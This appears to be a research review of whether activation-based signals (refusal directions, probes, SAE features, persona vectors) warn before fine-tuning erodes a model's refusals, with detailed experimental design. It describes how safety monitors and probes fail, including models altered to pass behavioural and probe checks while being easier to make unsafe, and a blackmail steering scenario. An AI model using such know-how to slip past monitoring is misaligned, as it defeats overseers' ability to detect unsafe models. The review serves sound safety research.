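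When Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal barely changed. It would therefore give no warning of refusal loss, or, if much longer training eventually weakened it, would give one only after refusals had declined.

The best reply is to monitor refusal instead, at the end of the prompt, where Cao and colleagues found a large loss of separation. However, Zhao, Huang and colleagues report on their project page that the model's internal signals for both harmfulness and refusal changed minimally. One study used harmful training data and the other used harmless data, which may explain the disagreement.

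### Forgetting that can be undone

Research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, provides a way to measure what survives inside a model. Davari and colleagues introduced the measure in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022). They fit a linear classifier for the old task to the model's activations, once before the new training and again afterwards:

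representation forgetting = accuracy of the classifier fitted before − accuracy of the classifier fitted after

If training only shuffled the order of the numbers in each hidden state, the model's old output layer would fail, but a newly fitted classifier would work as well as before, so representation forgetting would be zero. Davari and colleagues trained an image model on the ImageNet collection and then on scenes, birds and flowers. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but the accuracy of a refitted classifier fell much less.

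A projection onto a frozen direction would show the shuffle as a large change, so it and the refitted classifier can give different results that are both correct. The classifier measures whether information is still available, and a model can behave badly even when it is.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that some loss of safety is of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that give the model a new, obedient identity, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals from the original model, and the score returned to about 99%.

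Much of the safety training probably survived, because ten examples seem too few to rebuild it from nothing. But the score counts only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well. Giving the same ten refusals to a model with no previous safety training would show how much of the recovery depends on what survived.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment on factual knowledge. They taught a model about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model still had the old facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them correctly, and 96% when they repeated the test at the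 end of the new training. Since the retraining questions didn't contain the test answers, the model must have kept those facts.

Forgetting can partly reverse on its own. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. They then trained it on new people whose facts overlapped only with group B's. Accuracy on group A collapsed, then partly recovered, although the model never saw group A again. A slower, lasting decline followed.

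In their simplified model of this process, the input for each fact has one part in common with all other facts and one part of its own. If α is the strength of the common part, training on new facts initially moves the hidden state of every old fact at a rate of about

−α × average error gradient on the new facts

When the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, the errors point in the same direction, so all the old hidden states shift together towards the new answers. The old facts become unreadable, but the hidden states' positions relative to each other hardly change, so the information is preserved.

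The recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a larger shared shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the details of the new facts, the shift interferes with them, and further training removes it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline. In a transformer trained on the biographies, subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse, which supports this account.

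Most projection monitors average over prompts, so they can detect a shift shared by all prompts but miss changes that differ between prompts. Suppose three prompts all start with a projection of 5. A shared shift to 3, 3 and 3 lowers the average by 2, though the loss may be reversible. Separate changes to 7, 3 and 5 leave the average at 5, though two of the prompts have also moved by 2. A monitor could therefore flag a temporary loss and miss a permanent one. Recording the change for each prompt, as well as the average, would reveal both kinds of change.

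Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than refusals. Ordinary instruction data might produce a similar shared shift, because nearly every answer in it complies with the request, but their experiments don't test this.

### Probes that read the topic or the wording

A classifier fitted to activations, often called a probe, may succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies harmful behaviour. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, presented at ICML 2026) reports three such failures from a study of whether internal signals could reveal a harmful answer or action before the model produced it.

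In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was given the unsafe beginning of an answer, and probes on its activations were used to predict whether it would continue unsafely. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes fitted on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six cases.

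A probe can reach an AUC of about 0.8 by reading only the topic. Imagine equal numbers of prompts about two topics, where the model continues unsafely 80% of the time on the first and 20% on the second. If the probe gives every prompt on the first topic the same high score and every prompt on the second the same low score, its AUC is

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

The first term is the chance that a random unsafe case is on the first topic and a random safe case is on the second. The other term counts ties as half. Within either topic, this probe would be no better than guessing. This invented example shows why tests on new topics are necessary.

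Another test used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from the base version. The signal from this direction never crossed its alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model then continued an unsafe answer. Detecting that a model has gone through a particular fine-tuning is evidently much easier than predicting what it is about to do.

Fomin and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-27B with directions for emotions, in a scenario where the model could use blackmail. This affected its behaviour, but tests with directions for cats, weather and sports weakened the case that the effect was specific to emotion. A steering test therefore needs unrelated directions as a control.

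These results apply most directly to monitors that judge one conversation at a time. A monitor that gives every checkpoint the same prompts is better protected, because the topic of the prompts can't explain a change between checkpoints. It could still detect the topic of the training data instead of the harm in it. The extreme-sports control tests for this.

Wording causes similar problems for probes of harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported that such probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from familiar datasets. But a Llama-3.1-8B probe that scored 99.5% on its own datasets detected only 29% of the harmful requests in the unfamiliar HarmBench dataset. Part of that drop may come from a badly placed threshold, since the test measured accuracy rather than ranking.

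To isolate the effect of phrasing, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Llama probes trained on the original requests and Alpaca instructions wrongly labelled about 79% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes' accuracy on them rose to at least 96%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

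A study of Olmo 3 7B shows that a probe can score well even when the model has had little or no training. The researchers built harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints, starting from the untrained model. Even near the random starting weights, the directions separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones very well. An untrained network still produces different activations for different words, and these differences are apparently enough to separate the prompts.

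Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered the early AUC from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but it stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. On the structure-preserving pairs from Wang, Wei and colleagues, the untrained model scored near chance and later checkpoints did better, so training seems to add something beyond word recognition. Directions from later checkpoints could also change how often the finished model refused, but the earliest ones couldn't do so reliably.

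A probe that responds to the word "bomb" will keep working after fine-tuning because the word is still in the prompt. This weakens some of the evidence that models still recognise harm after they stop refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues' steering experiments are stronger evidence, because changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about harm. Repeating those experiments in models that have stopped refusing would be a more direct test than another probe.

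### Features that change more than the activations

Sparse-autoencoder features can make ordinary fine-tuning look dramatic. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on several tasks. At three layers, Chopra compared the cosine similarity of the activations before and after training with the similarity of their SAE features. These are the results for the deepest of the three layers after 2,000 training examples, using the largest SAE:

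| Training data | Similarity of activations | Similarity of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The features changed most after training on logical inference, a harmless task, so an alarm based on overall feature change would have been misleading. They also kept changing as training went on, which could easily look like a gradual warning.

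The contrast partly reflects how the two measures work. These SAEs set a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature's weight drops from 1.05 to 0. So a small change in the activations can switch many features on or off.

High cosine similarity can also hide a fairly large movement. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.96, the distance between them is

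√(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28

times that length. The activations therefore moved more than the figure of 0.960 suggests. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much of the fall in feature similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

None of this rules out monitoring features that have passed a steering test, such as OpenAI's toxic persona feature. But Chopra found that fine-tuning on several tasks disrupted features with no apparent connection to the task, so even these features need to be checked against harmless fine-tuning runs.

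### When behaviour and probes both look unchanged

A model can pass behavioural tests and still be easier to make unsafe than before. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* by altering three small chat models. The altered models refused harmful requests about as reliably as the originals, and jailbreak tests showed no consistent difference. A fixed probe on their activations also failed to distinguish them from the originals. But small, targeted disturbances inside the altered models made them comply with harmful requests much more often, while random disturbances of the same size had little effect.

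The altered models also lost their safety sooner under harmful fine-tuning, reaching a high rate of compliance within five training steps, compared with 10 to 25 for the originals. So two models can look equally safe on both kinds of test and differ greatly in how much harmful fine-tuning they can withstand.

Jiang and colleagues present this as proof that such models can exist but don't claim that ordinary training produces them. The fixed probe also measured only one internal signal, so another might have revealed the difference. But if ordinary fine-tuning sometimes makes a model easier to break before its answers change, a developer may have to disturb each checkpoint, or briefly train a copy of it on harmful data, to detect this.

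## How can the order be tested in controlled fine-tuning runs?

A small team could test the order for one model and one kind of harmful data with about 60 short fine-tuning runs. None of the experiments described so far combines many seeds, closely spaced checkpoints, a continuous behavioural measure and thresholds with equal false-alarm rates.

Training would probably take less compute than generating and judging the answers. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 500 steps of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on Mistral-7B took 2.2 hours on one GPU, so sixty runs of that length would take about 130 GPU-hours.

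### Runs that differ only in harm

The team needs a set of prompts with two answers each, one harmful and one harmless. For each of 20 seeds, it fine-tunes one copy of the model on the harmful answers and another on the harmless ones. Both copies in a pair start with the same adapter weights and see the same prompts in the same order, so any difference between them comes from the answers.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used 6,000 medical questions, each with a subtly harmful answer and a correct one. The model trained only on correct answers served as the baseline, because harmless fine-tuning can also change behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning and 79% after training on correct medical advice, but with only 35 requests, that drop could be noise.

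The two sets of answers should also match in length, because length alone can affect both the signal and the behaviour. Kaplan's second dataset initially had only risky financial advice, so another model wrote prudent answers of similar length and tone.

Testing for loss of refusal after harmless training needs a different control, because there are no harmful answers to replace. The model's own answers to the same prompts are a reasonable choice, since Fraser and colleagues found that training on them did much less damage.

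A few pilot runs should settle the learning rate and show roughly when behaviour changes. If the model starts misbehaving by step 10, no signal can lead by more than 10 steps, so the team should lower the learning rate until the misbehaviour starts well into the run. The rate also has to leave the model coherent. Nghiem and colleagues aimed for a learning rate that made them discard no more than about 20% of the final answers. Slower training might affect whether the signal or the behaviour changes first, and when each does, so the result would apply only to similar learning rates.

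### Fixing the measurements in advance

The team should choose the direction, layer, token position and measurement prompts using data that isn't in the test, such as financial advice if the test uses medical advice. Otherwise it could try many signals and report whichever moved first. If it tries 35 signals that behave independently, none of which truly leads, on six runs without ties, there is a 42% chance that at least one leads in all six.

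Selection can also exaggerate the size of an effect. Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behaviour and found a drop of about 18 percentage points in one of them, the model's willingness to turn down resources it didn't need. When Kaplan wrote new questions for that behaviour, the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with the second, but effects normally shrink somewhat on retesting when researchers pick them because they looked large.

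The test also needs a fixed definition of onset. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studies alarms for answers that get stuck repeating themselves. It dates the failure from the first token of the first loop and notes that dating it later would make every alarm look earlier. In a fine-tuning run, requiring two bad behavioural readings in a row but only one bad internal reading would likewise make the internal signal look earlier, so both measures should follow the same rule.

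The thresholds come from 19 additional harmless runs with new seeds. For each measure, the team finds the highest value in any of those runs and uses it as the threshold. If a new harmless run comes from the same data and procedure, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest value. The chance that the new run crosses the threshold is therefore

1 / (19 + 1) = 5%

This gives every measure the same expected false-alarm rate per run, however noisy the measure is. If the worst reading in the 19 runs was 5 misaligned answers out of 400, behavioural onset is the first checkpoint with at least 6, or 1.5%. That threshold is far more sensitive than a fixed 6% rule.

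The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. About 14% of sets of 19 runs would give a threshold whose actual false-alarm rate is above 10%. The 20 harmless runs in the main experiment provide a check, since each measure should give about one false alarm among them and would give four or more only about 6% of the time.

Using the highest value avoids assumptions about how the scores vary. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) sets the alarm for a sparse-autoencoder monitor at two standard deviations above the mean of clean fine-tunes and gives a false-positive rate below 2.5%. That rate assumes normally distributed scores with a known mean and standard deviation. Estimating both from 10 clean runs would raise the rate to about 4.5% for a single reading, and higher for a run with many readings.

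### What to measure at each checkpoint

If the pilot runs go wrong between steps 40 and 80, the team could save a checkpoint every 5 steps up to step 120. LoRA checkpoints are small because they contain only the adapters. At each one, the team would measure:

- the internal signal, such as a projection onto a frozen direction
- a continuous behavioural score, such as Haseeb and Tahir's ΔS
- a sampled behavioural score, from one answer to each of several hundred prompts.

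An internal signal can seem to change before behaviour does simply because the behavioural test is too coarse to detect small changes. The continuous score guards against this, and the sampled score shows whether the model actually gives harmful answers. Storing the average activation at every layer takes little space and lets the team calculate other projections later.

Before interpreting a change in scores, the team needs to know how much they vary when the model stays the same. Kaplan asked every model every question twice. On the questions about unneeded resources, a model's two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 models, about as many as expected by chance. A projection from the same model and prompts hardly varies between readings, so Kaplan estimated the projection's noise by comparing two models trained on the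 same data with different seeds.

Each behavioural score should come with its minimum detectable change, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With the same 180 questions, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about 3 points in Qwen and 8 to 11 points in Llama, whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many independent questions.

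A weak behavioural test can make almost any internal signal appear to lead. Parekh reports that the monitor detects training data with 1% harmful medical advice, whereas a test of generated answers detects nothing below 7.5%. But that test used only 30 prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time has about a 40% chance of giving none in 30 answers.

Reasoning models need another check, because reasoning before answering can hide a change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on data that was 75% harmful and compared it with the baseline model on the questions about unneeded resources. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned model gave good answers only 1.2 points less often than the baseline, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. The internal readings, which Kaplan took with reasoning off, rose steadily with the share of harmful data.

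Anyone who tested that model only with reasoning on would have concluded that its internal state had changed but its behaviour hadn't. The behavioural test should therefore use the same reasoning setting as the internal measurement. A separate test can use whatever setting the model's users will have.

The computing setup should also stay the same throughout. Kaplan's scores for the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, enough to create a false onset if a team moved to a new machine halfway through a run.

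### Onset is an interval

If behaviour is below its threshold at step 60 and above it at step 65, the crossing happened somewhere between those steps. The lead time is therefore also a range:

last behavioural reading below threshold − first signal reading above threshold < lead time < first behavioural reading above threshold − last signal reading below threshold

The table applies this to runs with checkpoints every 5 steps that end at step 120.

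| First signal reading above threshold | First behavioural reading above threshold | Possible lead time in steps | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 55 | Step 65 | Between 5 and 15 | Lead |
| Step 65 | Step 65 | Between −5 and 5 | Tie |
| Step 120 or earlier | Never | Unknown | Alarm without onset |
| Never | Step 65 | Below −55 | Lag |
| Never | Never | Unknown | No event |

A tie means only that any lead or lag between the internal signal and safety behavior was shorter than the checkpoint spacing. Closer checkpoints would show which changed first in some of these cases. For example, with readings every 2 steps, a true lead of 4 steps would never look like a tie.

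The results should also include runs in which behaviour never crosses its threshold. Suppose behaviour crosses in 12 of the 20 harmful runs, and the signal crosses first in all 12. If the signal also crosses in the other eight, 40% of its alarms are not followed by an observed loss of safety. Some of those eight models might have become unsafe later, so the team should extend their runs. Leaving these runs out, as Nghiem and colleagues' lead-time average does, would hide those alarms.

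### Counting leads, lags and ties

The sign test is a simple way to check whether leads outnumber lags by more than chance would explain. It ignores ties and treats each remaining run as a coin toss. If all n remaining runs are leads, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Leads | Lags | Ties | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.041 |

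The top row is Nghiem and colleagues' result, which gives no evidence of order in either direction. Saying that the alarm went off "at or before" the behavioural crossing in 20 of 24 runs can mislead, because it also went off at or after the crossing in 20 of 24 runs. Counting ties as successes and comparing 20 out of 24 with a coin toss would give p = 0.0015 for both claims.

The second row comes from Malhotra and colleagues, who compared when the shape of the activations and the models' next-token probabilities were changing fastest. The change in activations peaked first in five of nine comparisons, always by a single 5-step checkpoint, and the other four were ties. Leaving out the ties, five out of five would fall just short of the usual 0.05 cut-off even if all nine comparisons were independent. The evidence is weaker still because the comparisons came from only three models.

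Six leads out of six is the smallest result that reaches significance, but six runs are too few to plan for. If a signal truly leads in 80% of untied runs, a team would have a 38% chance of a significant result with 10 untied runs and about an 80% chance with 20, which is why the test uses 20 seeds. If many runs tie, the team would need to add seeds or space checkpoints more closely.

The sign test doesn't measure how long the leads are, so the team should also plot every lead time and report the median. To estimate the uncertainty in the median, the team can draw 20 runs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculate it. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the medians form a 95% confidence interval.

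Each draw must include all of a run's checkpoints. Twenty runs with 25 checkpoints each give 500 readings, but if readings from the same run have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. Malhotra and colleagues had a similar problem when they treated 64 overlapping samples of prompts from each checkpoint as independent, which made their results look far more significant than they were.

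The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. In Kaplan's study, another model wrote six versions of most questions, and Kaplan resampled all six together because their answers tend to agree. A timing study could resample both runs and questions, recalculating the behavioural threshold and onset each time. If the lead disappears in many resamples, it probably depends on a few runs or questions.

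### Would anything else have led?

A signal can lead consistently for reasons unrelated to safety. Fine-tuning moves the activations in many directions at once, so the team should repeat the analysis with 100 random directions and several unrelated ones, such as formality and humour. Each direction needs its own threshold from the 19 calibration runs. If 30 of the random directions lead by as much as the refusal direction, the lead isn't specific to refusal. When Nghiem and colleagues made this comparison for detection, the unrelated directions did much worse, but they didn't report those directions' lead times.

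A timing study could also include a few runs on unusual but harmless data, to see whether the signal responds to anything unfamiliar. Parekh also fine-tuned models on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens, at the same rates as the harmful advice. The monitor couldn't distinguish either from clean training, with an AUC of about 0.5.

Shuffling the order of the checkpoints can show whether a pattern depends on time. Malhotra and colleagues used shuffling to confirm that the activations changed most early in training. But it is a poor comparison for lead times because it can create a large artificial lead. If a signal is above its threshold only at the last 10 of 20 checkpoints, it first crosses at checkpoint 11. After shuffling, the first checkpoint above the threshold would be at about position 2 on average.

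Swapping whole runs works better. The team pairs the signal from one harmful run with the behaviour from another and recalculates the lead times. If the lead times are just as consistent as before, the signal may only reflect timing that all the harmful runs share, in which case an alarm set to go off at a fixed step, such as step 50, would work equally well.

The hardest baseline to beat is probably a forecast from past behaviour. Using half of the runs, the team fits a model that predicts ΔS 20 steps ahead from its current and earlier values, the training loss and the step number. The team then adds the internal signal to the model and checks whether predictions improve on the other half. This applies Granger's idea across many runs. A signal that doesn't improve the predictions adds no advance information, though it may still be easier to measure.

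*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that read a model's internal state, similarly recommends checking whether the model's full output probabilities already contain the information, and whether a classifier that reads only the input text does as well as one that reads activations. In fine-tuning, the comparable input is the training data. A filter that recognised the harmful medical advice would flag it before the first training step.

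### Testing cause

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on a direction by deleting it from the activations. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), deleting the refusal direction at every layer reduced refusals from 92–99% to 2–6%. Deleting a random direction changed nothing, so the drop depended on which direction was deleted.

Researchers can repeat the same test during training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) extracts the refusal direction again after each stage of fine-tuning and measures its size, its rotation and the effect of deleting it. Deleting it is necessary because its size and rotation don't show whether refusal still depends on it.

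A successful deletion shows that the answers depend on the direction at that checkpoint, but not whether the direction weakened before the answers changed, at the same time or afterwards. A signal can affect the answers without changing first. For example, adding enough to the logit of "Sure" will make the model begin with "Sure", but the logit margin is so close to the answer that it has little room to change before it.

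An intervention gives more information about order if it starts partway through training. When the signal has crossed its threshold and behaviour hasn't, the team could make three copies of the model:

- The first continues training normally.
- The second continues with the projection held at its original value.
- The third continues with a random direction held steady instead.

If only the second copy stays safe longer, the early internal change probably contributed to the later loss of safety. Du et al. and Nadaf intervened from the beginning of training, so their results don't separate the effects of early changes from those of later ones. The team would also have to check that the second copy still learns the training task, since Nadaf's intervention prevented such learning.

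### The Mistral-7B study

Lan and colleagues came close to this design by measuring behaviour, measuring internal structure and deleting directions in the same training runs. They compared two ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B. One was ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, and the other was R2D2, which trains a model to refuse jailbreaks while an automated search keeps improving them.

At five checkpoints, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's responses to safe prompts. These are the results for R2D2:

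| Step | Layer of the best direction | Success of fixed attacks | Success of new attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 0% | Not tested | 100% |
| 50 | 23 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 24 | 0% | Not tested | 100% |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

The early model resisted every attack because it refused every prompt, including the safe ones. Between steps 100 and 250, it started to answer some safe prompts, the attacks began to work again, and the best direction moved from layer 24 to layer 0. The internal change could have come up to 150 steps before or after the first successful attacks.

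The choice of behavioural test could change the conclusion. With a 6% threshold and the fixed attacks, behavioural onset falls between steps 250 and 500, so the internal change appears to come first. With attacks regenerated for each checkpoint, onset falls between steps 50 and 250, and the order is unknown again.

The jump between layers may also be less sudden than it looks. Lan and colleagues considered only directions whose deletion changed the responses to safe prompts by less than a fixed limit, then picked the best. A direction in a late layer could worsen gradually until it exceeded the limit or a direction in another layer scored slightly higher, and the "best" layer would then change suddenly. Tracking each layer's score separately would avoid this.

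The ordinary fine-tuning run can't show how safety erodes because it started from a base model with little safety to lose. Attacks already succeeded 64% of the time at the first measured checkpoint. The run is still a reason for caution about using the amount of drift as a measure of safety. By step 500, the refusal directions had rotated by up to 53° in the ordinary run and up to 43° in the R2D2 run, yet the fixed attacks succeeded 58% of the time in the ordinary run and 25% in the R2D2 run. This comparison is rough because the rotations are measured from different starting points.

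At step 500 of R2D2, deleting the best direction lowered the success of the fixed attacks from 25% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 23% to 36%. Deleting a refusal direction usually makes a model refuse less, so this direction, at layer 0, may have a different role from the earlier one at layer 24. At step 50, deleting three directions reduced refusals of safe prompts from 100% to zero, but every answer in a sample of 60 was empty or nonsensical. Any test that deletes directions should therefore include a check that the answers still make sense.

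These deletions show that the directions affected behaviour at particular checkpoints, but not when the directions began to change. Lan and colleagues saved the model every 5 steps, so they could narrow down the order by measuring the 29 checkpoints between steps 100 and 250. They used a single seed, so the result would describe only one run.

### Results for and against a leading indicator

The best evidence for a leading indicator would be a signal that crosses its threshold before ΔS does in at least 15 of 20 untied runs. The confidence interval for the median lead should lie entirely above zero, and the lead should be long enough for a developer to act on. The signal should raise an alarm in only about one in 20 of the matched harmless runs. Its lead should also be longer than the leads from nearly all the random directions, and it should appear again when the same frozen direction is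 used in runs with another kind of harmful data.

If the signal changes before the sampled score but at the same time as ΔS, it may still serve as a low-compute alarm, but the result would count against the idea that internal structure degrades before behaviour changes at all.

It would count more directly against a leading indicator if the signal lagged behaviour about as often as it led, or if its lead disappeared once the false-alarm rates were matched. It would also count against the indicator if the signal crossed its threshold in most of the harmless runs, or if it predicted later behaviour no better than past behaviour does.

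A non-significant sign test doesn't show that the two measures move together, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a lead. Kaplan's equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, is more useful here. If the range for the average lead is ±5 steps, any typical lead is too short to matter much, whereas a range of ±40 steps is inconclusive.

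Nghiem and colleagues' runs meet this standard fairly well, with a range of about ±4 steps if we treat the eight combinations of model and dataset that became dangerous as independent. That is reasonable evidence that their alarm is concurrent, but a signal chosen to predict later behaviour could still lead.

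## What can developers use these signals for?

Even if an internal signal changes only when a model starts to misbehave, it can still save a developer a lot of testing. Some other uses, such as checking a dataset before training on it or blocking bad answers from a finished model, don't depend on timing within a run.

### Screening checkpoints

The simplest use is to check the signal at every checkpoint and run a full behavioural evaluation only when it triggers an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues recommend their monitor for this because it is accurate but rarely gives early warning. How much work this saves depends on how much work calibration takes.

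Suppose a run has 13 checkpoints and a full evaluation asks 24 questions 50 times each, for 1,200 answers. Zhang and colleagues used a question set of this size. The developer evaluates the final model of every run, because the alarm can fail completely on an unfamiliar model. The alarm goes off in one run out of five, and the developer then also evaluates the flagged checkpoint and the one before it. This averages 1.4 evaluations per run, or 1,680 answers.

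Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 12 runs per model, or 156 checkpoints. That takes 187,200 answers with the full evaluation and 11,232 with their own 72-question test. The table compares the alarm with some alternatives, counted in generated answers:

| Plan | Calibration | Per run | Total for 10 runs | Total for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every checkpoint | 0 | 15,600 | 156,000 | 1,560,000 |
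| Activation alarm, calibrated with full evaluations | 187,200 | 1,680 | 204,000 | 355,200 |
| Activation alarm, calibrated with the 72-question test | 11,232 | 1,680 | 28,032 | 179,232 |
| The 72-question test as the alarm | 0 | 2,616 | 26,160 | 261,600 |
| Full evaluation of the final model, then a search back if it fails | 0 | 2,160 | 21,600 | 216,000 |

The search in the bottom row tests a checkpoint near the middle of the run, then one near the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 13 checkpoints it needs at most four more evaluations, provided the model doesn't become safe again after turning unsafe.

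By the 14th run, even the alarm with the larger calibration has taken less total work than fully evaluating every checkpoint would. But few developers would test that thoroughly, and the search takes less work than full evaluation. Even the alarm with the smaller calibration doesn't beat the search until the 24th run. The table also omits the compute for training the 12 calibration runs and reading the monitor's prompts, so it understates the work the alarm requires.

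An activation alarm makes most sense for a developer who fine-tunes the same model dozens of times, such as a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. It may also be worthwhile for one very expensive run, because it lets the developer stop early and save the remaining compute, while the search starts only after training ends.

Developers might be able to calibrate these signals with less work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, built detectors from a model's individual neurons, the units that make up its layers, without any labelled examples. They chose neurons partly by looking at the passages that activate each one most. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who tracked such neurons across checkpoints would still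 need some harmless runs to set the alarm threshold.

### Forecasting before training

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a personality trait, such as malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how Chen and colleagues' method automatically extracts one from a plain description of the trait.

Chen and colleagues also proposed using these vectors to check training data. The developer runs the dataset's answers through the untouched model, does the same with the answers that the model itself gives to those prompts, and compares their average projections onto the vector v:

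projection difference = average h·v for the dataset's answers − average h·v for the model's own answers

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answers removes much of the effect of topic. For example, questions about serial killers would probably raise the projection onto a malice vector whatever the answer. A large positive difference suggests that training will push the model towards the trait. OpenAI's steering results are consistent with this, since strengthening the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o made bad advice easier for it to predict.

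An average can hide a small amount of bad data. If 5% of the answers project 10 units higher than the model's own answers and the rest project the same, the average difference is only 0.5, so a developer should look at individual examples too. A malice vector would also be the wrong tool for predicting loss of refusal from harmless data such as Alpaca, whose answers weaken refusal without being malicious.

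Zhang and colleagues predicted which questions a model would answer badly after harmful fine-tuning. Before that fine-tuning, they ran evaluation questions through the models and measured how strongly each question's activations projected onto 150 random directions. They fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that drops inputs with little predictive value, to predict each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. It worked with activations from either the base model or the instruct model.

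The base model's answers were less informative. On the two larger question sets, its harmlessness scores correlated with the fine-tuned models' scores at about 0.30 on average, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation.

The regression has to be trained on the scores of an already fine-tuned model, so using it on a new run assumes that the same kinds of question will get bad answers again. That assumption is only partly true. Zhang and colleagues note that if the starting model alone determined which questions got bad answers, every harmful dataset would produce nearly the same pattern, which is not what they found. The regression could also be relying on the topic of each question.

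Even a rough forecast could reduce the number of answers needed for behavioural tests. Zhang and colleagues' largest set has 1,414 questions, which takes 70,700 answers at 50 per question. Testing only the fifth of the questions forecast to produce the most misalignment would take about 14,000. The misalignment rate on those questions would be higher than the rate for the whole set, so the developer couldn't compare it with a threshold based on all the questions.

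### Holding a projection steady

If drift contributes to the loss of safety, a developer can also try to prevent it. Du and colleagues call their training penalty ProCon, short for projection constraint. Before training, ProCon records the projection z₀ of every token in the training answers onto the original refusal direction, at every layer. During training, it recalculates each projection as zₜ and adds the changes to the loss:

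total loss = ordinary training loss + α × sum of |zₜ − z₀|

The sum covers all layers and answer tokens and is averaged over the examples. In the earlier toy example, the drop in projection from 11 to 8.4 would add 2.6α at one layer and token.

Setting the penalty strength, α, to 0.1 or 0.2 typically reduced both the rotation of the refusal direction and the loss of safety, without hurting performance on the training task. Setting it to 1 or 2 made the models even safer, but also made them worse at learning the task.

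Du and colleagues saw the refusal direction rotate most sharply in the first pass through the data, so they applied a strong penalty early in training and then switched to ordinary fine-tuning. This protected safety more effectively, and the models stayed safer even after the penalty ended, which is some of the better evidence that early internal changes contribute to later safety loss. But a strong penalty also slows everything else the model learns at the start, so some of the benefit may not be specific to refusal.

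The final version of ProCon also adds about 1,000 safety-related examples to the training data. Du and colleagues report that it balanced safety and task performance better than existing methods in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, both with benign data and with data that included deliberate attacks. They also cite earlier work in which 3% safety data was enough to make fine-tuned models safer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples rather than the penalty.

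### Does a signal still warn after training on it?

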